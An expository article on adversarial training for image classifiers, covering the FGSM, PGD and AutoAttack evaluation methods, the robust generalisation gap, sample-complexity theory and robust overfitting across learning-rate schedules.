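# The robust generalisation gap in adversarial training, and whether cheaper training schedules close it

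## Adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training makes a neural network harder to fool by training it on examples that an attack algorithm has altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. The attack is rerun as the network changes. Most of the research concerns image classification. The method is slow, because the attack has to run on every training image, and its benefits carry over poorly to new images. A network can withstand attack on nearly all its training images but only about half of new ones. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) recorded a failure rate of 51.4% on unseen images at the end of one standard run.

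### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier at the time, classified an image. They shifted each pixel value by the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, which is too small for a person to see.

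Their explanation is that networks behave too much like linear functions. If a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by εmn. This effect grows with the number of inputs, even though each input moves by only ε, and even a small colour image of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 inputs.

The perturbation radius ε is the largest change the attacker may make, and its meaning depends on how the change is measured. Under the ℓ∞ limit, no single pixel value may move by more than ε. The usual choice for small images is 8/255, which is 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Under the ℓ2 limit, ε caps the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of squares), usually at 128/255, or about 0.5. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 can shift all 3,072 pixel values at once,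 producing a change of length 1.74, well over the ℓ2 limit. An attacker under the ℓ2 limit can instead concentrate the change on a few pixels and move a single value by half its range. Researchers choose these radii so that the correct label should stay the same. Robustness within them is a minimum requirement, since many other harmless-looking changes fall outside both limits.

### The training objective and the two standard attacks

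Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, f the network with weights θ, δ the attacker's change, and ℓ the loss, a number that is large when the network is wrong. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered images. In practice, for each batch, the attack searches for a δ that gives a high loss, and the training algorithm then treats δ as fixed and takes one gradient step on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when δ maximises the loss exactly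 and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, solves the inner problem in one step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The formula moves every pixel value as far as the limit allows in the direction that raises the loss, which would be the best attack if the loss were linear in the image. The loss of a deep network is not linear, so a step of full length ε can overshoot or end where the loss is not much higher.

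Projected gradient descent with K steps (PGD-K) takes several shorter steps and looks at the gradient again before each one:

1. Start from a random change δ⁽⁰⁾, with each value drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered image x + δ⁽ᵗ⁾ and move every value by a step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back into the allowed region. For the ℓ∞ limit this means clipping each value to the range from −ε to ε.
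4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until K steps are done.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Suppose α is 2/255, ε is 8/255, and one pixel value is 7/255 above the original. A positive gradient raises the difference to 9/255, and clipping reduces it to 8/255. If the gradient is negative at the next step, the difference falls to 6/255. FGSM cannot make such corrections because it takes only one step from the clean image, which moves every value with a nonzero gradient to the edge of the permitted range. Training on this narrow set of changes can leave a network with almost no resistance to PGD.

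Mądry and colleagues trained their network for small images with seven PGD steps of size 2/255. They tested whether PGD solves the inner problem well by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD would withstand any gradient-based attack. This conjecture has held up well as a guide to training, but less well as a guide to testing.

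Many later methods keep this structure and change the loss. The best known is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) derived in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* by splitting robust error into natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the network gets wrong, and boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. The TRADES loss has one term for accuracy on clean images and another that penalises differences between the network's outputs on a clean image and on its attacked copy. A parameter λ sets the balance between the two terms, with a smaller λ favouring robustness.

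### What the attack costs

Most of the computation in training goes into passes, each made up of one forward computation through the network and one backward computation of gradients. Ordinary training needs one pass per batch. PGD-K needs K passes to build the attack and one more to update the weights, so T epochs, or T runs through the training set, take about (K+1)T passes per example. *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) uses this count. By the same count, FGSM training takes twice as much computation as ordinary training, PGD-7 eight times as much and PGD-10 eleven times.

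With everything else equal, the number of passes accurately predicts relative training time. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, timed three methods on the same network and graphics card. An epoch of free adversarial training, which computes the attack and the weight update in a single shared pass, took 13.08 seconds. FGSM training took 25.36 seconds and PGD-7 took 104.94, so the ratios are 1 to 1.9 to 8.0.

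Everything else is seldom equal, though. On the same hardware, the original public code for PGD-7 needed 1,456 seconds per epoch, nearly 14 times as long for the same number of passes per batch. That code trains a different network and lacks mixed-precision arithmetic, which does much of the calculation with lower-precision numbers. Mixed precision alone cut the time for free adversarial training on larger images by about a quarter. When Wong and colleagues enlarged the images in stages during a run, the time per epoch rose from 23 minutes to 114. The number of epochs can outweigh all of these differences. Their PGD-7 run reached 45% robust accuracy in 10 epochs and 17 minutes, whereas the original recipe's 205 epochs would have taken more than three days. A claimed speed-up can therefore come from fewer passes, which are a property of the attack, or from a smaller network, better arithmetic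 or a shorter run, which are not.

### Datasets, networks and schedules

Most of the experiments use four labelled image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32×32 pixels, in ten classes such as aeroplanes and frogs. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images spread over 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. SVHN contains small photographs of house-number digits. ImageNet has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and the usual ℓ∞ radius there is 4/255 instead of 8/255.

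Most of the networks are ResNets or WideResNets. A ResNet groups its layers into blocks with shortcut connections around them, and the number in a name like ResNet-18 is how many layers it has. PreAct ResNet-18 is a variant that reorders the operations in each block. A WideResNet has more channels in each layer, so WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers and is ten times the standard width. It is much slower to train and usually more robust.

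The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, follows one of two schedules. A piecewise schedule holds it constant and then cuts it sharply at set points, such as epochs 100 and 150 in Rice and colleagues' runs. A cyclic schedule raises it linearly from zero to a maximum and then lowers it again, typically within a few dozen epochs.

### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every change the limit allows. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead report the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after a particular attack. This figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a loose one if the attack is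 weak, because a better attack might have succeeded where this one failed.

The results of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10 show the looseness. The same network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after PGD-7 and 45.8% after PGD-20.

However, adding steps to PGD does not always make the attack stronger. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to two causes. The first is its fixed step size, which makes the loss level off after a few iterations, often at a poor value. The second is its usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network assigns the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's raw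 output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any of its decisions. Researchers call it gradient masking when a defence makes gradients less useful to attacks, in this or a similar way, without removing the adversarial examples.

As a remedy, Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The first is Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that starts with a large step, halves it whenever progress stalls, and resumes from the best point found so far. The second is a version of Auto-PGD that targets each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. Its loss uses ratios of differences between output scores, so rescaling the scores has no effect. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image. Each attack runs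 only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

The variety of attacks matters because they fail on different networks. The table gives Croce and Hein's results for five published CIFAR-10 networks, at a radius of 8/255 for all but the last, which uses 0.031 (about 7.9/255). The first three use kinds of adversarial training already described. The other two defences, adversarial interpolation training and k-winners-take-all, had published figures that looked much better.

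| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy as first published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
| FGSM training with random start | 83.34% | 46.06% | 45.90% | 43.21% |
| Free adversarial training | 86.11% | 46.19% | 43.66% | 41.47% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.25% | 68.7% | 71.40% | 36.45% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 52.4% | 39.99% | 18.50% |

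AutoAttack lowers the published robust accuracy of the three ordinary networks by three to five points. It lowers that of the other two by more than 30, which moves them from the top of the list to the bottom. Small corrections can also change a ranking. In the published figures, free adversarial training is slightly ahead of FGSM training, but under AutoAttack it is nearly two points behind, even though the FGSM network is smaller.

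Accuracy under AutoAttack is still only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. In a 2019 checklist, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises, Carlini and colleagues call for attacks that are diverse, have converged, and are adaptive, meaning designed against the particular defence being tested. AutoAttack meets the first two criteria fairly well but cannot meet the third. The public leaderboard RobustBench therefore has a separate column for the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. One entry falls from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% in that column, and k-winners-take-all falls further, to 7.40%. Most such cases involve unusual components that interfere with gradients. The two columns nearly always agree for plainly trained networks, and in April 2026 the highest-ranked entry stood at 73.71% in both. However, *Auto-ART*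 (2026), a survey and testing framework, cites a finding that even TRADES, an ordinary loss, shows gradient masking under certain settings.

Older papers, and the training curves in newer ones, mostly rely on PGD, which takes far less compute. Their results are hard to compare because the test settings vary. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) collects published accuracies in one table, but the attacks range from FGSM to PGD with 1,000 steps, at several radii and on networks of very different sizes. The table lists TRADES at 84.03% on CIFAR-10 under a ten-step version of an attack by Carlini and Wagner. Under AutoAttack at the same radius, its robust accuracy is 53.08%. The first figure therefore can't be used to rank TRADES against a method tested with PGD-20, because the attacks differ in strength.

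The robust generalisation gap is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set. The two accuracies are comparable only if they are measured with the same attack at the same radius. If the training images were attacked with PGD-7 and the test images with AutoAttack, part of the difference would come from the change of attack.

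## What the gap is and why robust learning needs more data

The robust generalisation gap defined above is a difference between two accuracies. Theoretical work usually deals instead in risk, the average loss on attacked inputs. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, define the gap as the risk over the whole data distribution minus the risk on the n training examples:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x_i+\delta),y_i)$$

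If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is the same as robust error and the definitions agree, with the test set used to approximate the whole distribution. Under other losses they can differ. For example, if a network already gets an attacked test image wrong and further training makes it more confident in the wrong answer, the loss rises but the accuracy does not change.

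Measured robust accuracies are only upper bounds on the true ones, so the measured gap between training and test accuracy can be larger or smaller than the true gap. It is too large if the attack is weaker on training images, and too small if the attack is weaker on test images. The measured gap is also subject to sampling error, since a robust accuracy near 50% on 10,000 test images has a standard error of half a percentage point.

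### Other differences that papers call gaps

The best-to-final drop is the difference between the best and final robust test accuracy in a single run, so it does not use accuracy on the training set. It measures robust overfitting, the decline in robust test accuracy late in training.

Some papers use "robust generalization gap" to mean the difference between clean and robust accuracy on the test set. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) use it this way in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* and conclude that this difference is inevitable. They also prove that the gap in the sense used here can be small. Some networks have almost no robust training error and low robust test error, provided that the classes are well separated, the data are of high quality and the perturbation radius is small. The proof constructs such networks but does not show that training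 would find them.

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*, study the "cross generalization gap", the clean test loss of a robust model minus that of an ordinary one. They prove that in a simple model with a strong enough attacker, this gap grows with every added training example, even where more data helps with another kind of gap.

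Work on single-step methods often compares training procedures. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) aim to reduce the "gap" between single-step and multi-step training, meaning a shortfall in robustness on the same test.

These quantities can differ widely for one network. In an invented example, FGSM training ends at 95% robust accuracy on the training set and 45% on the test set, after a test peak of 52%. Clean test accuracy is 85%, and PGD-7 training would have reached 48% robust test accuracy. The robust generalisation gap is then 50 points, the best-to-final drop is 7 points, the difference between clean and robust test accuracy is 40 points, and the shortfall against multi-step training is 3 points.

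### Why a small gap is not enough

The figures in this table are also invented. All three methods face the same attack.

| Method | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 45% | 50 points |
| B | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| C | 40% | 38% | 2 points |

Method C has the smallest gap and the worst robustness. In the extreme case, a network that predicts the same class for every image has 10% robust accuracy on both the training and test sets of CIFAR-10, so its gap is zero.

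Robust test accuracy equals robust training accuracy minus the gap, so a smaller gap helps only if training accuracy falls by less than the gap does. From A to B, the gap shrinks by 40 points and training accuracy falls by 35, so test accuracy rises by 5. From B to C, the gap shrinks by another 8 points but training accuracy falls by 20, so test accuracy falls by 12. A low-compute schedule that trains on weak attacks or stops early could also narrow the gap while lowering test accuracy, so judging it requires both robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy.

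### The gap on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Real networks can behave much like method A. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a WideResNet against PGD on CIFAR-10. The network classified almost all of the attacked training images correctly, but its robust accuracy on the test set was only 47%, a gap of about 50 points. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so the gap on clean images was at most about 13 points. Most of the failure to generalise was therefore specific to attacked images.

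By contrast, on MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits, the same procedure reached around 90% robust accuracy on the test set, close to its robust accuracy on the training set.

CIFAR-10 images of different classes are far enough apart that a classifier could in principle withstand every permitted attack on them. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement that puts the separation between classes at 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an attacker with a radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, can't move two images of different classes to the same point. The difficulty is learning a robust classifier that also works on new images.

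Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the dataset may be too small. To test this, they trained networks on nested subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN and attacked them with PGD-20. At each subset size, they kept the best result over several training radii and network sizes so that a poor choice of settings would not distort the comparison. On all three datasets, reaching a given level of robust test accuracy took significantly more examples than reaching the same level of clean accuracy. SVHN was the most informative because it has more than 600,000 training images. Clean accuracy on SVHN levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

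### A model in which robustness needs more data

To find out whether the extra examples are truly necessary or only a weakness of current methods, Schmidt and colleagues analysed a problem simple enough for proof. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d numerical inputs:

$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma z$$

The unknown vector θ* has length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The noise vector z has independent standard normal entries, and σ sets the noise's strength. An attacker may shift every input by up to ε. When σ is large, a single input carries almost no information about the label, but many together can determine it.

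They proved three results for noise of order d^(1/4), where c, c′ and c″ stand for constants:

- **Theorem 4.** If σ ≤ c·d^(1/4), a single training example is enough to learn a linear classifier with at most 1% clean error, with high probability.
- **Theorem 5.** For ε between ¼·d^(−1/4) and ¼, a linear classifier that averages the examples has at most 1% robust error, with high probability, once n ≥ c′·ε²√d. For smaller ε, one example is enough.
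- **Theorem 6.** If n ≤ c″·ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is almost as bad as guessing. Here σ is proportional to d^(1/4), and nature draws θ* at random from a standard normal distribution.

For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, up to a logarithm.

The scaling is easiest to see for the averaging classifier when every entry of θ* is +1 or −1. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023), a set of lecture notes, gives a similar short argument.

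1. Multiply each training example by its label and take the average. The result is the weight vector

$$\hat w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i = \theta^* + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,g$$

where g is again standard normal noise. The classifier answers with the sign of the score ⟨ŵ, x⟩, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights.

2. For a new clean example with label +1, the average score is about d. Its random variation has a standard deviation of σ√d·√(1 + σ²/n). With one training example and a large σ, that is roughly σ²√d, which is well below d if σ² is well below √d. This is the condition in Theorem 4.

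3. The attacker shifts each input by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. When σ/√n is much larger than 1, the average absolute weight is about 0.8·σ/√n, and the score falls by about 0.8·εdσ/√n.

4. The classifier survives if this fall is smaller than d, which requires

$$n > \frac{2}{\pi}\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2 \approx 0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$$

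With σ proportional to d^(1/4), the right-hand side is proportional to ε²√d.

The same errors in the weights have different effects in steps 2 and 3. Random noise in a clean example shifts some inputs in the direction of their weights and others against them, so most of it cancels and the total grows only as √d. The attacker shifts every input against its weight, even where the weight is mostly error, so the shifts add up and the total grows as d.

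### A worked case

With d = 10⁸, σ = 30 and ε = 0.25, the weights learned from one training example have errors with a standard deviation of 30 around true values of ±1. Clean test examples still score 10⁸ on average, with a standard deviation of 9×10⁶, so a score below zero would be an 11-standard-deviation event. The attack lowers the score by 6×10⁸, six times its average, so practically every test example is misclassified.

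The approximate formula gives 0.64 × 0.0625 × 900 = 36 examples. A fuller calculation keeps the ±1 in each weight and the noise in the test example, and it gives these values for the averaging classifier:

| Training examples | Clean test accuracy | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 35 | 100% | 100% | 2% | 98 points |
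| 38 | 100% | 100% | 72% | 28 points |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 1 point |

So about 40 examples are enough for robust classification, while one is enough for ordinary classification. If the input dimension d rises 16-fold and σ doubles to 60, in proportion to d^(1/4), robust classification needs about 155 examples, while one is still enough for ordinary classification.

The table also shows a robust generalisation gap similar to the one on CIFAR-10, though more abrupt. Robust training accuracy is perfect throughout because every training example is part of the average. With 40 examples, each one adds about 2×10⁹ to its own score, and the attack subtracts only about 10⁸. The classifier has memorised the noise in its training examples, which protects only those examples.

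The published guarantees are looser than this direct calculation. The general version of Theorem 5 requires about 470 examples here. The formula behind Theorem 6, with θ* drawn at random, rules out good robust accuracy after one example but rules out almost nothing after two or more, so it leaves open whether a better rule could work with fewer than 40.

### Why no algorithm escapes the bound

The proof of Theorem 6 uses the best estimate of θ* that can be made from n examples. Because θ* is drawn at random, this estimate, m, is the average from step 1 multiplied by n/(σ² + n), which shrinks it towards zero. Given only these examples, new examples with label +1 follow a normal distribution centred on m, and those with label −1 follow the same distribution centred on −m.

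If every entry of m is at most ε in size, the attacker can subtract m from the positive examples and add it to the negative ones. Both classes then follow the same distribution centred on zero, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The largest entry of m is roughly √(n/(σ² + n)) times √(2 log d), which stays below ε until n is of order ε²σ²/log d.

The attacker in this argument uses one fixed change for each class and needs no knowledge of the classifier. A robust classifier exists, but there are too few examples to find it. If the weight vector is θ* itself, with entries of ±1, the average score is d and an attack lowers it by only εd.

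### How thresholding removes the extra cost

The result depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed the Bernoulli model, in which each coordinate of an input is +1 or −1. Coordinate i equals yθ*ᵢ with probability ½ + τ and −yθ*ᵢ otherwise, where θ*ᵢ is +1 or −1. One example is again enough for ordinary classification if τ is at least of order d^(−1/4).

To be robust here, a linear classifier needs on the order of √d/log d training examples when τ is of order d^(−1/4) and ε is of similar size. When ε exceeds 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, however many examples it is trained on. A simple non-linear step solves the problem by setting every non-negative input to +1 and every negative input to −1 before classification. The attack then has no effect for any ε below 1. For example, an attacker with ε = 0.9 can lower an input from 1 to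 0.1, but thresholding returns it to 1. With this step, one training example is enough for robust classification too.

MNIST images are close to this model because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer, the network needed significantly fewer examples to reach a given robust accuracy. At a radius of 0.1, a network with this layer was nearly as robust as the best then known, even with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference. The theory predicted both results, which supports its explanation of why the two datasets differ.

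### What the bound means for training schedules

A training schedule is part of a rule that turns n labelled examples into a classifier. Theorem 6 applies to every such rule, however many attack steps or epochs it uses, so in the Gaussian model extra computation cannot make up for having too few examples.

The bound is a minimum, so schedules can still differ in how well they use the examples they have, and a poor method can fall far short of what the data allow. In the worked case, plain averaging needs about 40 examples for 99% robust accuracy, while a classifier that keeps only the sign of each averaged weight needs about 97.

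Nobody knows how much of the 50-point gap on CIFAR-10 comes from this minimum. CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072 inputs, so for ε = 0.25, ε²√d is about 3.5 examples, compared with 50,000 in the dataset. We can infer little from this comparison, because the model assumes that ordinary classification takes only one example and measures ε relative to a signal of size 1 in each input. The equivalent signal and noise for photographs are unknown.

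Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons why the bound might not apply to real images. The images could have much less noise than the model assumes, or an algorithm could incorporate useful prior knowledge. Theorem 6 is about methods that must work for most values of θ*, whereas a convolutional network has assumptions about images built into its structure.

The conclusion also does not hold for every way of counting examples. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, theorists ask how many examples guarantee an error close to the best in a given class of classifiers, whatever the data distribution. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that the best possible robust learner needs at most a constant factor more examples than the best ordinary learner.

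This is compatible with the Gaussian result because the PAC figure is for the hardest distribution. For linear classifiers with d inputs, ordinary learning on that distribution already takes on the order of d examples, far more than √d. In the worked case, ordinary and robust learning would each take on the order of 100 million examples, compared with 1 for ordinary learning and 40 for robust learning on the Gaussian distribution. Robust learning needs many times more examples than ordinary learning when the ordinary problem is easy.

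The PAC result also may not apply to adversarial training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes problems where minimising the attacked loss on a sample takes arbitrarily more examples than ordinary learning, and some where no number is enough. The explanation is that the learner must choose a classifier from a given class. As Chen and colleagues recount, Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that a rule with this restriction can fail, while a rule without it can succeed. Adversarial training has this restriction because it tunes the weights of one fixed architecture.

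### Label noise as another source of the gap

Factors other than a shortage of examples can also produce a gap. More and colleagues start from Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, according to which a model needs many more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than to fit it at all. Smoothness here means a small Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which the model's output can change as its input changes.

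Their argument uses squared loss and an attacker who can move an input by a distance of at most ρ. The attacker can change the output of a smooth function by at most Lρ. If the clean training loss is R, the robust training loss is therefore at most (√R + Lρ)². Suppose that the labels contain unpredictable noise with variance ν. No function can have an expected loss below ν on new data, with or without an attacker. Subtracting one from the other gives

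$$\mathrm{Gap}_\rho(f) \;\ge\; \nu - \big(\sqrt{R} + L\rho\big)^2$$

Suppose, with invented values, that ν = 0.04 and R = 0.01, so the function fits its training labels more closely than the noise should allow. If Lρ is 0.05, the gap in loss is at least 0.04 − 0.0225 = 0.0175. A function that fits label noise smoothly must have a robust gap, because attacks on the training inputs barely move its predictions away from the memorised labels. If Lρ is 0.1, the lower bound falls to zero, and for a steeper function the inequality gives no information.

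More data makes noise harder to memorise smoothly. For a model to fit below the noise level, L must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d). In three dimensions, 50,000 examples make that factor about 37. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions, it is 1.004, and a million examples would barely raise it. More and colleagues also derived a bound for functions whose robust loss is already small, which does depend on the attack radius. This bound is informative only when a term proportional to n^(−1/d) is small, and for CIFAR-10 n^(−1/d) is 0.996. They ran no experiments, and image classifiers rarely use squared loss. The work shows how label noise can cause a gap but does not estimate the gap's size for images.

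### When memorising the training set does no harm

A network can also fit its attacked training set almost perfectly and still be robust on new data. This is a form of benign overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data without losing much test accuracy. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* that this can happen in a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how much weight to give each one.

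In their model, one patch contains a signal that determines the label and all the others contain random noise. The signal has length ‖μ‖, the noise in each of a patch's d values has standard deviation σₚ, and the signal-to-noise ratio is SNR = ‖μ‖/(σₚ√d). The attacker may move each patch by a distance of up to τ. There are three regimes:

- **Small radius.** If τ is at most of order ‖μ‖ divided by a logarithm of the network's width, the network learns to attend to the signal much as it would without attacks. Benign overfitting occurs once N·SNR² exceeds some constant, where N is the number of training examples.
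- **Moderate radius.** If τ is larger but still below the order of ‖μ‖, the attacks keep attention spread almost evenly over the patches, and the network behaves like a linear model. It needs a higher N·SNR², and its training time is longer by a factor equal to the number of patches.
- **Large radius.** If τ is at least ‖μ‖, every possible classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

In the small and moderate regimes, robust training loss falls to nearly zero while robust test error is at most

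$$\exp\!\big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\,(1-\tau/\|\mu\|)^2\big)$$

for some constant C. The bound gets worse as τ approaches the strength of the signal.

This result is consistent with the Gaussian model. There the signal has length √d and the noise has strength σ, so SNR is 1/σ, and N·SNR² exceeds a constant only if N is at least proportional to σ². The averaging classifier had the same requirement for a fixed ε. In the table for the worked case, the classifiers with 35 and 40 examples have memorised their training sets equally thoroughly, but the memorisation is harmless only for the one with 40. The label-noise argument does not conflict with this result, because the signal patch in the transformer model always matches the label.

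Experiments by Zhang, Ding and colleagues support the condition. On artificial data with 2 to 22 training examples, a boundary at a constant value of N·SNR² separated high robust test accuracy from low. When they fixed the signal-to-noise ratio, training loss fell in every case, but robust test accuracy rose only if N was large enough. They found the same pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet after rescaling the images and adding noise to control the ratio.

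Ordinary CIFAR-10 training is far outside the conditions of the proof. The theorem requires the number of values in each patch to exceed the square of the number of training examples. For 50,000 training images, that is 2.5 billion values per patch, while a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

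## Training length and robust overfitting

On CIFAR-10, memorising the attacked training images harms robustness on new ones. In ordinary training, people usually train for as long as their computing resources allow, because test error keeps falling or levels off even after the network fits every training image. In adversarial training, however, robust test accuracy declines late in the run, which Rice and colleagues named robust overfitting. In their standard run, robust test error was lowest about halfway through, so the second half of training made the network less robust.

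### One training run

Rice and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. They attacked both the training and test images with PGD-10 at a radius of 8/255. The learning rate was 0.1 for the first 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50.

Shortly after the cut at epoch 100, robust test error dropped suddenly to 43.2%, its lowest value in the run. It then climbed for the rest of training, while robust training error kept falling, and averaged 51.4% over the last five epochs. That average is 8.2 points above the lowest value, or about 820 more errors on the 10,000 test images.

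Clean test error fell slightly, from 13.9% at the most robust checkpoint to 13.4% at the end of training, so someone watching only clean accuracy would have kept the less robust network. Robust training error was also still improving, so it didn't reveal the overfitting either. Robust overfitting shows up only on images that the network has not trained on, whereas a stronger attack on the training images is enough to expose catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse that can happen in FGSM training.

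### Other datasets and training methods

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on four datasets and under both kinds of limit. The table gives robust test error under PGD.

| Dataset | Limit | Best checkpoint | End of training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 points |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 points |
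| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 points |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 points |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 points |

The ImageNet increases are the largest and the least precise. Rice and colleagues did not train these networks from scratch. They took published robust networks and continued training them at a low learning rate. Robust error then swung widely from epoch to epoch, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five epochs of the ℓ∞ run. The best figure of 62.7% is a low point on that noisy curve, and the published network had started at 66.4%. The damage is still far larger than the noise. (The paper gives inconsistent radii for the ℓ2 run on ImageNet. The experimental details put it at 3.)

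Robust overfitting also occurred with other training methods. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, robust error under PGD rose from 45.0% to 50.6% with the TRADES loss. With FGSM training it rose from 53.7% to 59.8%, even though the network never collapsed. A single-step schedule that avoids catastrophic overfitting can therefore still lead to robust overfitting if it runs long enough.

### Learning-rate cuts

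Since the best checkpoint came just after a learning-rate cut, Rice and colleagues tested whether a gentler schedule would help. They used a PreAct ResNet-18, a smaller network whose lowest robust error under the piecewise schedule was 46.7%. The alternatives were:

- **Multiple decay:** lower the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs, from 0.1 to 0.01, over 500 epochs.
- **Linear decay:** hold the rate at 0.1 for 100 epochs, lower it steadily to 0.01 over the next 50, then hold it there for 50 more.
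- **Cosine:** lower the rate from 0.1 to 0 along a cosine curve over 200 epochs.
- **Cyclic:** raise the rate from 0 to 0.2 over the first two fifths of the run, then lower it to 0.

All four still overfitted, and none of their best checkpoints matched the piecewise schedule's. The smoother schedules only made the curve's minimum shallower and its rise more gradual. The cyclic schedule came closest to avoiding a decline, since its best checkpoint was near the end of the run, but extending it to 300 epochs made both the best and the final networks worse.

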